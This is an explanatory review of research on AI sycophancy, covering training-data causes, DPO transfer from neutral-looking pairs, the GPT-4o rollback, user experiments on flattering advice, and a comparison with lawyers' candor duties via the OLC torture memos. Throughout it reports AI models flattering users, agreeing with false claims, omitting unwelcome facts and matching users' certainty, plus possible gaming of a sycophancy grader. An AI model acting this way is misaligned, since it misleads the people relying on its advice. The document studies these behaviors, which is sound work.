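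Raters tended to choose more agreeable answers, but often because the user was right. Their preference for inappropriate agreement was much smaller, at most 2.3 percentage points. They also disliked unjustified disagreement. In 6.3% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, only the rejected answer wrongly challenged the user, while in 2.2% only the preferred answer did. This preference against unjustified disagreement is about twice as large as the preference for inappropriate agreement in the same data, so a developer who removed every sign that people like agreement would also lose useful information.

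A small average can hide a strong preference for agreement in some cases. When Chatbot Arena users made false claims about moral or personal matters, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by a gap of 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, it was more often the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. When the stakes were high, the preference for agreement was stronger in Chatbot Arena but weaker in HH-RLHF. These preferences may therefore depend heavily on who rates the answers and what the developer asks them to judge.

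A model trained on many examples of agreement with users who are right may learn that agreeing earns rewards, and may then agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it by training models on the three collections.

AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. Its instructions for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained to satisfy instructions emphasizing 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when trained on instructions emphasizing the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

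### Agreement that is harder to see

Raters and automated graders can easily recognize "You're absolutely right", but agreement can be subtler. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rate omission, such as leaving customs duties out of the report on Canada, as more agreeable than a neutral answer, even though the model hasn't endorsed anything. The manager might well give that report a thumbs-up.

Another form is certainty matching, in which a model bases its confidence on the user's instead of on the evidence. If the manager is sure that Canadian shops will reorder, the assistant says they "will" when it should say they "might". The assistant can also play down strong evidence because she sounds doubtful.

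False balance means hedging a correct claim to avoid seeming dismissive of people who aren't in the conversation. For example, an assistant might say that opinions differ on whether untreated pine rots in the rain, because some suppliers deny it. Similar hedging can support a user's false belief. In one of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the sycophantic answer sounds even-handed by calling the science complex and still debated, although the scientific consensus strongly rejects the link.

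### Sycophancy from neutral-looking data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found a case where removing every sycophantic answer from the training data would not have prevented sycophancy.

Blank and colleagues studied OLMo 3, whose developers have published its training data. One stage of its training was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. To measure sycophancy, they challenged the model's correct answers to 1,000 factual questions with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward.

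The data contained no obvious cause. Only 4% of the examples had more than one exchange, and none showed a model wrongly giving in to a user. The preferred answers agreed with the user's stated view slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When just one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. A general reward for agreement therefore doesn't explain the result.

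The explanation seems to be which models wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B had written the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B had written the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, but swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 more versions on answers from different pairs of models. The more sycophantic the model that wrote the preferred answers was relative to the one that wrote the rejected answers, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to become.

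DPO seems to teach a model the overall difference between the two writers, including habits that no single answer reveals. Training on the preferred answers alone, without the contrast, produced less than half the increase. Removing 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs, chosen by a method designed to find the examples responsible for a behavior, did not help, probably because many pairs each carried a little of the signal.

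The 0.6% rate may not be a success, because the test included no challenges to wrong answers. Swapping the answers also trains the model to prefer the weaker writer's work. The trained models were small, and the test covered only one kind of sycophancy. There is no evidence that this process contributed to the GPT-4o update. But developers often train on answers written by other models, and they may not be able to rule it out just by reading those answers.

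### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a launch. This would apply even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good, a policy that would have changed the decision to release the April update. OpenAI also planned to let some volunteers try models before release, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

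In its earlier explanation, OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help when bad advice disappoints people later, but a person who never discovers that the advice was bad may stay satisfied.

The commercial pressure remained. When a less flattering model, GPT-5, replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the new model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

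### Measurements of later models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports sycophancy scores (lower is better) of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, and 0.040 for a GPT-5 version that reasons at length before answering. In early tests on real conversations, the main model was sycophantic 69% less often with free users and 75% less often with paying users.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the tests relied on a similar grader, the model may partly have learned to meet that grader's criteria. A single score also can't show which kind of sycophancy fell. LaMontagne explains in *AI Sycophancy* that researchers at MIT are separately measuring "numerical" sycophancy, which moves an answer toward the user's belief, and "verbal" sycophancy, which consists of flattery and reassurance. An assistant could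 stop calling the manager brilliant and still raise its estimate of her chances.

Tests by outside researchers also suggest uneven progress. On the messages that Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote for their invented users, with no profile attached, GPT-4o agreed inappropriately about 28% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 5%. The rate was 0.2% for Claude 4.6 Opus, 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 42% for Grok-4. None of the messages contained a claim that the researchers had labeled valid, so these rates don't measure how often the models disagree with valid claims.

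Developers have also begun to report on excessive criticism. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to add unnecessarily judgmental caveats. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. That category describes tone, so the increase doesn't show that the model's assessments became too harsh.

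## What flattering and candid AI advice does to people's decisions

A flattering answer does little harm if the reader would have made the same decision anyway. Two large studies published in 2026 tested how AI advice changes people's judgments, and their results seem to contradict each other. One found that flattering advice made people more certain they were right and less willing to apologize. The other found that ordinary AI advice moved people away from their own leaning, even though the advice was measurably slanted toward it.

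### Advice about quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the person to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the person's side. Participants read a reply that either sided with them or said they were in the wrong, then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to make amends. In the other experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

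The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were after flattering replies than after critical ones, on seven-point scales.

| | Imagined conflicts (804 people) | Imagined conflicts (801 people) | Real conflicts (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical AI reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

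Much of the flattering AI's influence may have come from what it left out. In fewer than 10% of its replies about real conflicts, it asked the user to consider how the other person saw things. Participants did not seem to notice the slant. Similar shares spontaneously described the flattering AI (7%) and the critical AI (8%) as objective. In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, some participants read that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Those who read that it came from an AI trusted it less but were influenced just as much.

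The results for real conflicts are harder to interpret because the experiment compared a sycophantic AI with one that always criticized the user, and neither gave an independent assessment. The critical AI's instructions, printed in a preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), told it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" whatever the user had done. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some of these users were probably in the right.

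People rated themselves at about 5.2 out of 7 after talking to the flattering AI and 4.2 after talking to the critical one. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral AI, partly because they found that people often read neutral replies as approval, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. This is less of a problem for the imagined conflicts, where the critical replies at least matched what most forum users thought.

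### What the 49% means

Cheng and colleagues also report that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. News reports differ on what this figure means. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives 48% more for one set of questions. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats the 49% figure in its text but gives the gaps for individual models in percentage points.

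On general advice questions in the preprint, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the answers that took a clear side, while the models did so in 87% on average.

The overall 49% appears to be an average of three such figures. The other two are 51%, for forum posts whose writers people had judged to be in the wrong, and 47%, for statements describing harmful or dishonest acts. Neither figure is a good comparison with humans, because the human rate for the forum posts was zero by selection and the researchers gave no human rate for the statements.

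Even the 48-point gap depends on which answers are counted. Cheng and colleagues left out answers that took no clear side, which made up more than two-thirds of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. With those included, humans explicitly endorsed the user's action in 12% of answers and the models in 25% on average, so the gap shrinks to 13 points, though the models still endorsed it about twice as often. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

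### Thirty decisions, with and without AI

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each, from a set of 30. Participants decided, for example, how much to invest in a fund, how much money to share with a stranger, or what a taxpayer owed. Most of the decisions affected their pay. After reading each problem, they said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or first chatted for a few minutes with an AI, which normally learned their leaning from the opening message. In half of the chats the AI behaved much like ChatGPT, and in the other half it was also instructed to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

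The ordinary AI favored the participant's leaning. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a point if that point supported the leaning, and 62% of the points it raised did.

Among people who decided alone, those who leaned toward a higher answer ended up 1.03 standard deviations above those who leaned toward a lower one. A chat with the ordinary AI reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, with each group moving about 0.11 toward the other. The more flattering AI, which took the participant's side in 77% of its points, reduced the gap by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

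Few experts expected this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 experts, and 82% predicted that the AI would push the two groups further apart. Only six predicted both that a sycophantic AI would bring the groups closer together and that its sycophancy would weaken this effect.

Some of the effect may be an artifact of three decisions having only two options. A person leaning toward one option could only keep that preference or switch, so anything that made people less consistent would narrow the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these three tasks with people's stated certainty, the overall effect fell from 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations in comparable estimates.

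A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions, but on tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after a chat with the ordinary AI, which random inconsistency would not produce. People also became more certain of their choices. The more flattering AI raised their certainty more than the ordinary AI did and appeared to reduce their errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant.

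### How slanted advice can still correct a leaning

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people tend to overlook reasons against the side they lean toward, so even a biased adviser can tell them more about the other side than about their own.

Suppose there are ten reasons for the furniture company to launch in Canada and ten against, all equally good. The manager is keen to launch and has already thought of eight reasons for and two against. An assistant that doesn't know which ones she has considered mentions five for and three against, which is close to the ordinary AI's slant. On average, its answer gives her one new reason to launch and 2.4 new reasons not to, even though it favors launching.

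If the assistant mentions six reasons for and two against, which is close to the more flattering AI's slant, she learns on average 1.2 new reasons for and 1.6 against, and the two nearly cancel out. If it mentions eight reasons for and none against, everything she learns moves her further toward Canada.

A less slanted assistant might therefore do more good than the ordinary one. Across the tasks, the gap narrowed by about 0.011 standard deviations less for each extra percentage point of supporting arguments. If that relationship continued below the levels tested, an assistant that split its points evenly would narrow the gap by roughly another 0.13 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test such an assistant, so their experiment shows that ordinary AI advice can be better than none, but not how much its sycophancy reduces the benefit. An even split also isn't always right,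 since the evidence may favor one side.

### Why the studies reached different answers

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different comparison groups. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who consulted an AI with people who consulted nobody, while Cheng and colleagues compared people whom an AI supported with people it criticized. Flattery could therefore make people less willing to apologize than criticism does, even if ordinary AI advice is better than no advice. In both studies, adding flattery moved people toward what they already thought.

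The studies also measured different outcomes. In the quarrels, people rated their own conduct and said what they intended to do, but nobody checked whether they later apologized. In the 30 decisions, people made actual choices, usually for small sums of money. It may be easier to change how people feel about a quarrel than how they allocate a bonus, or to change what they say than what they do.

The effect probably also depends on the kind of question. An AI can help with a tax problem by doing the arithmetic. In a quarrel, it usually has only the user's account, and the most useful thing it can offer is the other person's perspective, which the flattering AI rarely offered. People may also care more about being a good friend than about being good at forecasting a company's earnings. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on questions of identity and ego.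 The manager's question falls in between, because it is a business decision but she may have staked her reputation on the launch.

People may also resist correction on political opinions. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments that compared an ordinary chatbot, one told to validate people's views, one told to question them, and one that talked about cats and dogs. Conlon and Schwardmann, citing this research by Rathje and colleagues, report that ordinary models had no effect on political attitudes, while the validating and questioning versions sometimes did.

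### When the AI supplies only the evidence

An ordinary AI can do harm when it gives no arguments against the user's view. In the number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used, one group got its sequences from ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about which to pick. In this group, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random sequences. More people dropped out of the random group, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

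People using the ordinary chatbot succeeded less often than those who saw random sequences, but became more confident. Over three rounds, their confidence in their answer rose by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Confidence fell by 57 points among those who saw random sequences, presumably because the numbers repeatedly didn't fit the rules they had guessed.

When the chatbot was told to praise people warmly, but not told how to choose sequences, 11.8% of people found the rule. This was no worse than with the ordinary chatbot, which suggests that the choice of examples did more damage than the praise. Every group worked with a chatbot, so the puzzle results don't contradict the finding that ordinary AI advice can be better than no advice. The puzzle also gave people only examples, whereas more than a third of the points in Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chats went against the user's leaning.

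Hall and Hart (2026) studied how much thought people put into a conversation. According to Lee's (2026) Korean article about the experiment, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, 438 people each discussed a romantic or relationship problem with an agreeing, a challenging or an ordinary chatbot. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts in more depth. The ordinary chatbot had similar effects to the agreeing one.

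Lee notes that the experiment did not test whether anyone made a better decision, and that each person had only one conversation. The decisions can be serious. Lee cites a South Korean government survey in which 449 of 1,019 recent users of generative AI had consulted it about mental health or for counseling. Of those, 17.8% said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey can't show whether flattery played any part.

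### Whether people want to be flattered

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones, trusted the flattering AI more, and were about 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues argue that this creates "perverse incentives" for companies to build flattering assistants rather than candid ones, because companies train models on users' ratings and profit when people return. They conclude that the market won't fix the problem by itself and want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release.

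Hall and Hart's participants also liked the agreeing chatbot more than the challenging one and were more eager to use it again. But in both studies the alternative was an AI meant to disagree, which people might dislike even if they don't want flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for extra flattery. Their participants rated the more flattering AI slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later task, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of model had a larger effect, with people 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o.

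Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help reconcile these results. They tested four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. The ordinary version had no special instructions, two were told to flatter to different degrees, and an "objective" version was told to put accuracy first, stay respectful, and not disagree for its own sake. When simulated users pushed back on its answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the ordinary version 60%, and the most flattering version 9%.

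About 200 people then discussed political topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and about 200 others asked one for feedback on emails they had written. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The two flattering versions scored no better than the ordinary one. Which version people used had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions or on the quality of their finished emails. However, people who discussed politics with the objective version were more likely to lose confidence in their views than those who used the ordinary one.

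With only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could have missed modest differences. But their results fit the idea that people have come to expect about as much flattery as ordinary assistants provide, so they rate an assistant lower for providing less but not higher for providing more. Users also had little chance to notice and reward the objective version's greater accuracy, because neither task had many facts to get wrong.

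This would give companies a reason to keep flattery at about its present level rather than increase it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. All the models gave more points for the user's leaning than against it, but the slant had not grown significantly since 2024. The researchers suggest that companies may already have settled near the level of flattery users like best.

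The GPT-4o update of April 2025, however, is evidence that flattery attracts users, since those in OpenAI's A/B test reportedly preferred the updated model and returned to it more often. The update changed other things too, so flattery may not have been the only attraction. But the test measured real users' behavior over time, which the experiments did not. A person might rate a flattering chatbot no higher after a few minutes and still come to rely on it over months.

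Demand probably also depends on the question. People have an obvious reason to prefer accuracy when they want a tax bill calculated, but they may want comfort when they are upset after an argument. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more interested in using AI for problems that were complex or had a correct answer, and less interested in using it for moral ones. Still, nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice, according to a survey cited by Cheng and colleagues.

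### Tone and content

MIT researchers who distinguish "numerical" from "verbal" sycophancy doubt that the verbal kind is always harmful. LaMontagne reports their argument that people may accept advice more readily when it is given kindly, as a friend might give it. A nervous new employee might need encouragement to use good advice at all, while an experienced manager might trust an assistant more without the compliments. The team is running an experiment that varies tone and answer separately to find out when each helps.

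The existing evidence suggests that content matters more than tone. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined conflicts, some replies were warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, whichever verdict they read. In the experiment with real conflicts, both AIs had instructions to be polite and empathetic, so the difference in their effects came from their verdicts. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of how a chat affected people's choices, and flattering language was the worst.

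These results suggest that an assistant can be kind without making its criticism less persuasive, though they don't show that kindness makes criticism more persuasive. An assistant could tell the manager that her pricing is sound and that she has obviously worked hard on the plan, and still put the chance of success at 40%. The kindness becomes a problem if the assistant raises that figure or avoids mentioning the missing customs budget to spare her feelings.

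Removing an AI's compliments could make matters worse if it still shifts its position toward the user's. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment by Sun and Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. People became suspicious when the chatbot both complimented them and shifted its position toward theirs, but they often found it more authentic when it shifted its position in a neutral tone. Developers who respond to complaints about flattery by making a model sound drier may therefore remove the sign that would have warned users not to trust its answers.

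## Written duties of candor for lawyers and for AI assistants

American lawyers have had a written duty to give unwelcome advice since 1983, when the American Bar Association (ABA) adopted Model Rule 2.1. The rule requires a lawyer to "exercise independent professional judgment and render candid advice". Nearly every state has since adopted it, and Washington State Bar News' *RPC 2.1* (2025) notes that the wording has hardly changed. AI developers now publish similar instructions for their assistants. The lawyers' rule was severely tested when the US Justice Department had to decide whether its own lawyers had broken it.

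### What Rule 2.1 asks

Under the official comment on the rule, as adopted in Nebraska (Nebraska Judicial Branch, *§ 3-502.1. Advisor*), the client is entitled to the lawyer's honest assessment, even if it involves facts the client would rather not face. The lawyer may try to keep up the client's morale and put the advice "in as acceptable a form as honesty permits", but should not hold back candid advice because the client will dislike it.

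Rule 1.2, reprinted in the American Bar Association's *Variations of the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (2021), also requires lawyers to follow the client's decisions about the objectives of the work. The comment published by the Minnesota Legislature gives the client "ultimate authority" over the purposes of the work, within the limits of the law and the lawyer's professional obligations. Chandler writes in the Michigan Bar Journal that lawyers should counsel clients rather than control them, even when a client makes a decision the lawyer would not.

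The two rules are compatible because they cover different questions. Suppose the furniture company's manager wants to sign a contract with a Canadian distributor, and her lawyer thinks one clause would let the distributor keep her customers if the two businesses fell out. She decides whether to sign, but her wishes don't change what the clause means, and her lawyer shouldn't read it more favorably because she is eager.

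### What the CIA wanted in 2002

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) tells the president and federal agencies what the law allows. Its opinions bind the executive branch, and courts never review many of them. In April 2002 the CIA asked OLC how the federal law against torture applied to interrogations. The agency was holding Abu Zubaydah, whom it described as one of al-Qaeda's most senior members.

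On August 1 Jay Bybee, the head of OLC, signed two opinions that his deputy, John Yoo, had drafted with a junior lawyer. One interpreted the torture law in general terms. The other, which was classified, approved ten specific techniques, including waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on a prisoner's face to make him feel he is drowning.

The fullest account of how they wrote the opinions is *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), a report by the department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility. John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel, told investigators that he had wanted "maximum legal protection" for CIA officers. He had even asked the department to promise in advance not to prosecute them, but Michael Chertoff, who ran its Criminal Division, refused.

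On July 15 Yoo told the junior lawyer that the general opinion would not discuss legal defenses to a torture charge or the president's wartime powers, because nobody had asked about them. The next day the two met with the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and then began writing sections on both subjects. Patrick Philbin, another deputy, thought the sections were unnecessary and recalled Yoo replying, "They want it in there." But Yoo told investigators that he, Bybee and Philbin had thought the opinion was incomplete. The ethics office thought someone at the July 16 meeting had probably asked for the additions, perhaps because the CIA could not get the promise it wanted.

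Yoo and Bybee denied that anyone had pressured them to approve the techniques, much as the analysts who assessed Iraq's weapons denied skewing their judgments. But lawyers can know what a client wants without being pressured. Rizzo recalled that he never doubted Yoo would approve waterboarding.

### What the opinions left out

The general opinion concluded that physical pain amounts to torture only if it is as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. It based this partly on health-benefit laws, which mention severe pain as a possible sign of a medical emergency but don't define it. It also argued that punishing interrogators who acted under the president's wartime powers might be unconstitutional, and that the interrogators might be able to plead necessity or self-defense.

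The ethics office found that the opinions repeatedly included what helped the CIA and left out what didn't:

| What the opinions relied on | What they left out |
|---|---|
| A Supreme Court case that discussed the necessity defense | A later case warning that the earlier one had not settled whether courts could allow that defense when Congress had not |
| "Leading scholarly commentators" who supported a self-defense argument | The fact that the only support was one law review article |
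| Parts of the history of the UN Convention Against Torture that favored a narrow ban | In the discussion of defenses, the convention's statement that no exceptional circumstances justify torture |
| The experience of American troops who had undergone the techniques in training | The CIA's own warning that the results might not apply to a prisoner who thought the treatment would never end |

The classified opinion also omitted that the United States had prosecuted Japanese soldiers after the Second World War, and a Texas sheriff in 1983, for forms of water torture.

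Some of this looks like more than carelessness. While Yoo was preparing a similar opinion for the Pentagon in 2003, Bybee questioned whether "commentators" should be plural. According to the ethics office, Yoo kept the plural and added a citation to a second article, which did not support the argument.

The general opinion also cited the same legal textbook for opposite readings of "imminent". It interpreted the word as almost immediate when discussing threats of "imminent death", which the torture law forbids, but some 30 pages later it argued that an attack need not be about to happen to count as imminent for self-defense. The ethics office pointed out the absurd result that a prisoner could be justified in killing an interrogator over a threat that did not count as a threat of imminent death.

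The ethics office found that the errors consistently made the law look more permissive than it is. Honest mistakes should sometimes make it look stricter, so this pattern is better evidence of a slant than any single error. A lawyer can always find an innocent explanation for one missing case.

Yoo also seems to have avoided giving the client an outright "no". He told investigators that one proposed technique, mock burial, was so clearly illegal that he had never seriously considered approving it. But according to Rizzo, OLC told the CIA that approval would take longer if the list included mock burial, and the CIA dropped it. The CIA avoided an illegal act, but a candid adviser would have told it that mock burial was against the law.

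### A misconduct finding that was not adopted

Jack Goldsmith, who took over OLC in October 2003, withdrew the Pentagon opinion and later the general one, which had leaked to the press in June 2004. In December 2004 OLC published a replacement that removed or corrected much of the analysis. But in 2005 Steven Bradbury, who then ran OLC, replaced the classified opinion with new ones that again found the techniques lawful. The new opinions were more careful. The ethics office had concerns about their objectivity but did not find misconduct. In January 2009 President Barack Obama barred officials from relying on any interrogation opinion the department had issued under Bush after September 11.

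In July 2009 the ethics office concluded that Yoo had committed intentional professional misconduct by putting his wish to accommodate the client above his duty of candor, and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded the same duty. David Margolis, a senior career official, reviewed these findings and refused to adopt them. Margolis (2010), in *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct*, stressed that he was not endorsing the opinions. But he was not persuaded that the ethics office had identified a "known, unambiguous" obligation that the men had broken, as its own definition of misconduct required. He also refused to let the office refer them to their state bars. ABA Journal's *DOJ Plans No Sanction of Yoo and Bybee Over Terrorism Memos* reports that the department settled on "poor judgment", with no discipline.

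Margolis had some good reasons for caution. The ethics office acknowledged that it had little guidance from past cases on applying Rule 2.1 to this kind of advice. It therefore relied partly on statements of OLC's principles written in December 2004 and May 2005, after Yoo and Bybee's opinions. It also omitted its usual framework from its first two drafts and withdrew one of its legal criticisms after Yoo and Bybee responded.

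His decision is harder to defend on the specific misstatements. A lawyer doesn't need a detailed rule to know not to describe one article as several. The vagueness of "candid" is a weak excuse if the ethics office was right that Yoo knowingly exaggerated his support.

Margolis himself criticized the opinions. In a passage quoted by Elephant Journal, he faulted the general opinion for often failing to reveal counterarguments and overstating its certainty. Truthout's *DOJ Report on Torture Memo* quotes his fear that Yoo's "loyalty to his own ideology and convictions" had clouded Yoo's view of his duty to the client. Margolis thought Yoo's extreme view of presidential power was sincere.

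If so, Yoo might have reached the same conclusion about the president's powers for a client who hoped to hear the opposite. That part of his advice could then have been independent, but it still wasn't candid. The ethics office found that Yoo knew he held a minority view and should have told the client so. A duty that only forbids bending to the client's wishes would not cover this failure, which can also occur when a client picks an adviser who already holds a convenient opinion.

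### Rules for unwelcome legal advice

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) has since written down its working practices. *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005) describes the office's reputation for giving candid and independent advice, even when it conflicts with what policymakers want. *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010) makes this an obligation that applies "always", requiring OLC to give its best understanding of the law rather than an advocate's defense of what an agency wants to do.

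The 2010 memorandum also sets out steps that would have made some of the failures of 2002 less likely. OLC should address the significant arguments on all sides. It should also avoid abstract questions; Goldsmith had called the general opinion a "blank check" because the CIA could use it to justify new techniques. A second deputy must review each draft along with copies of the key sources. If time is short, the opinion should make that clear.

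The two memoranda differ on who may see a draft. In 2005 OLC usually showed drafts to the agency requesting the opinion, mainly to check facts. By 2010 it did not ordinarily circulate them outside the office, although it could still share parts of the analysis. The 2010 practice makes it harder for an agency to ask for changes before the lawyers have settled on an answer. But OLC still asks the agency for its own legal analysis at the start, so the assessment isn't blind to the agency's view.

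OLC is also supposed to help the president achieve lawful goals. When it decides that a proposal is illegal, it should suggest a legal alternative where it can. The manager's lawyer could likewise propose a safer clause when he warns her about the distributor's contract.

Neither memorandum sets a penalty for ignoring it. Both leave enforcement to OLC's leaders, and the head of the office signed the 2002 opinions.

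### What the AI documents ask for

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a constitution it published in January 2026. The constitution forbids even white lies, as well as false impressions created with technically true statements or selective framing. A report on the Canadian launch that left out customs duties to keep the manager happy would violate it, even if every sentence were true. Its guidance is that Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and it also forbids flattery and sycophancy.

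The 2025 versions of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, instruct the assistant to help users rather than flatter them or always agree. The facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The assistant should not change its position solely to agree with the user, which leaves room to change it when the user's evidence warrants it. When users ask for criticism of their work, the assistant should give constructive feedback instead of simply praising it.

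The table compares these texts with the lawyers' rules.

| | Lawyers' rules | Claude's constitution (January 2026) | Model Spec (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteering adverse facts | Generally wait for the client to ask, but a serious legal risk may require a warning | Share relevant information by default, unless other considerations outweigh it | Don't deliberately withhold facts that would materially change the user's understanding |
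| Stating confidence | Rule 2.1 doesn't mention it, beyond requiring candor | Be calibrated and open about confidence | Express uncertainty when the user needs to know how far to trust the answer |
| Tone | As acceptable as honesty permits | Compassionate, but not misleading or deliberately vague | Empathetic, without changing position just to agree |
| Who decides | The client decides the objectives | People decide matters within their own purview | The user decides, once the assistant has raised any concern |
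| Arguing one side | Proper for an advocate, but not a substitute for advice | Persuasive writing on request is not lying | The assistant can argue a position on request |

The AI documents set a higher standard than the lawyers' rules for volunteering information and stating confidence. This is reasonable because a client can usually question a lawyer over several meetings, while a user may act on a single answer.

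Requests to argue one side are harder for an assistant to handle than for a lawyer. A lawyer normally knows whether the client wants an advocate or an adviser, and the ethics office essentially complained that OLC had acted as an advocate when the CIA was entitled to advice. An assistant often has to guess from a short message, and the request can change mid-conversation. If the manager gets her one-sided pitch and then asks, "So you think this will work?", the assistant should stop arguing for the plan.

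The instruction to be supportive may also come from a business building a product on the model. Claude's constitution allows such a business to give Claude a persona and restrict what it discusses, but not to make it deceive users. A coaching app could therefore have Claude sound cheerful, but could not have Claude tell the manager that a weak plan is strong.

### What happens after a breach

A lawyer who breaks the rules can be disciplined and even lose the license to practice, but cases are rarely based on Rule 2.1. According to an ABA commentary that the ethics office quotes, disciplinary authorities invoke it much less often than rules against specific threats to independence, such as conflicts of interest. It is easier to prove that a lawyer had a financial interest in a deal than that the lawyer's opinion of the deal was insincere.

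An AI assistant cannot lose a license for breaking a written duty of candor, as a lawyer can. The documents that set out an assistant's duties work mainly by guiding how developers train the model and judge its answers, and training may not produce the behavior they describe. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, but the GPT-4o update two months later still made the model sycophantic, partly because OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy.

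Developers have one advantage over a bar association, which is that they can correct a model without proving that it meant to mislead anyone, and the correction reaches all of its users. But the company that wrote the document usually also decides whether the model has violated it, and may profit from agreeable answers. The Justice Department had a similar conflict when it judged its own lawyers, though its ethics office at least published detailed evidence that outsiders could examine.

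### Are these duties too vague to test?

The outcome for Yoo and Bybee supports the objection that a duty of candor is too vague to enforce. After reading the same opinions, one part of the department found intentional misconduct, while another could not find a clear rule that the lawyers had broken. People who grade an assistant's answers may disagree in the same way about whether a reply was kind or evasive.

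Much of that problem comes from using the duty to punish people. It would be unfair to end a lawyer's career for breaking a rule whose meaning was unclear at the time. A model isn't owed fair warning, so a developer can retrain it after an answer that was poor but broke no clear rule.

Testers can also turn a vague duty into specific checks, as the ethics office did when it looked up each citation and asked what the opinions had omitted. For an assistant, they could plant a serious flaw in a business plan and check whether the reply mentions it. They could also reverse the user's leaning and compare the answers. The Model Spec's rule that facts should not depend on phrasing almost describes the second test.

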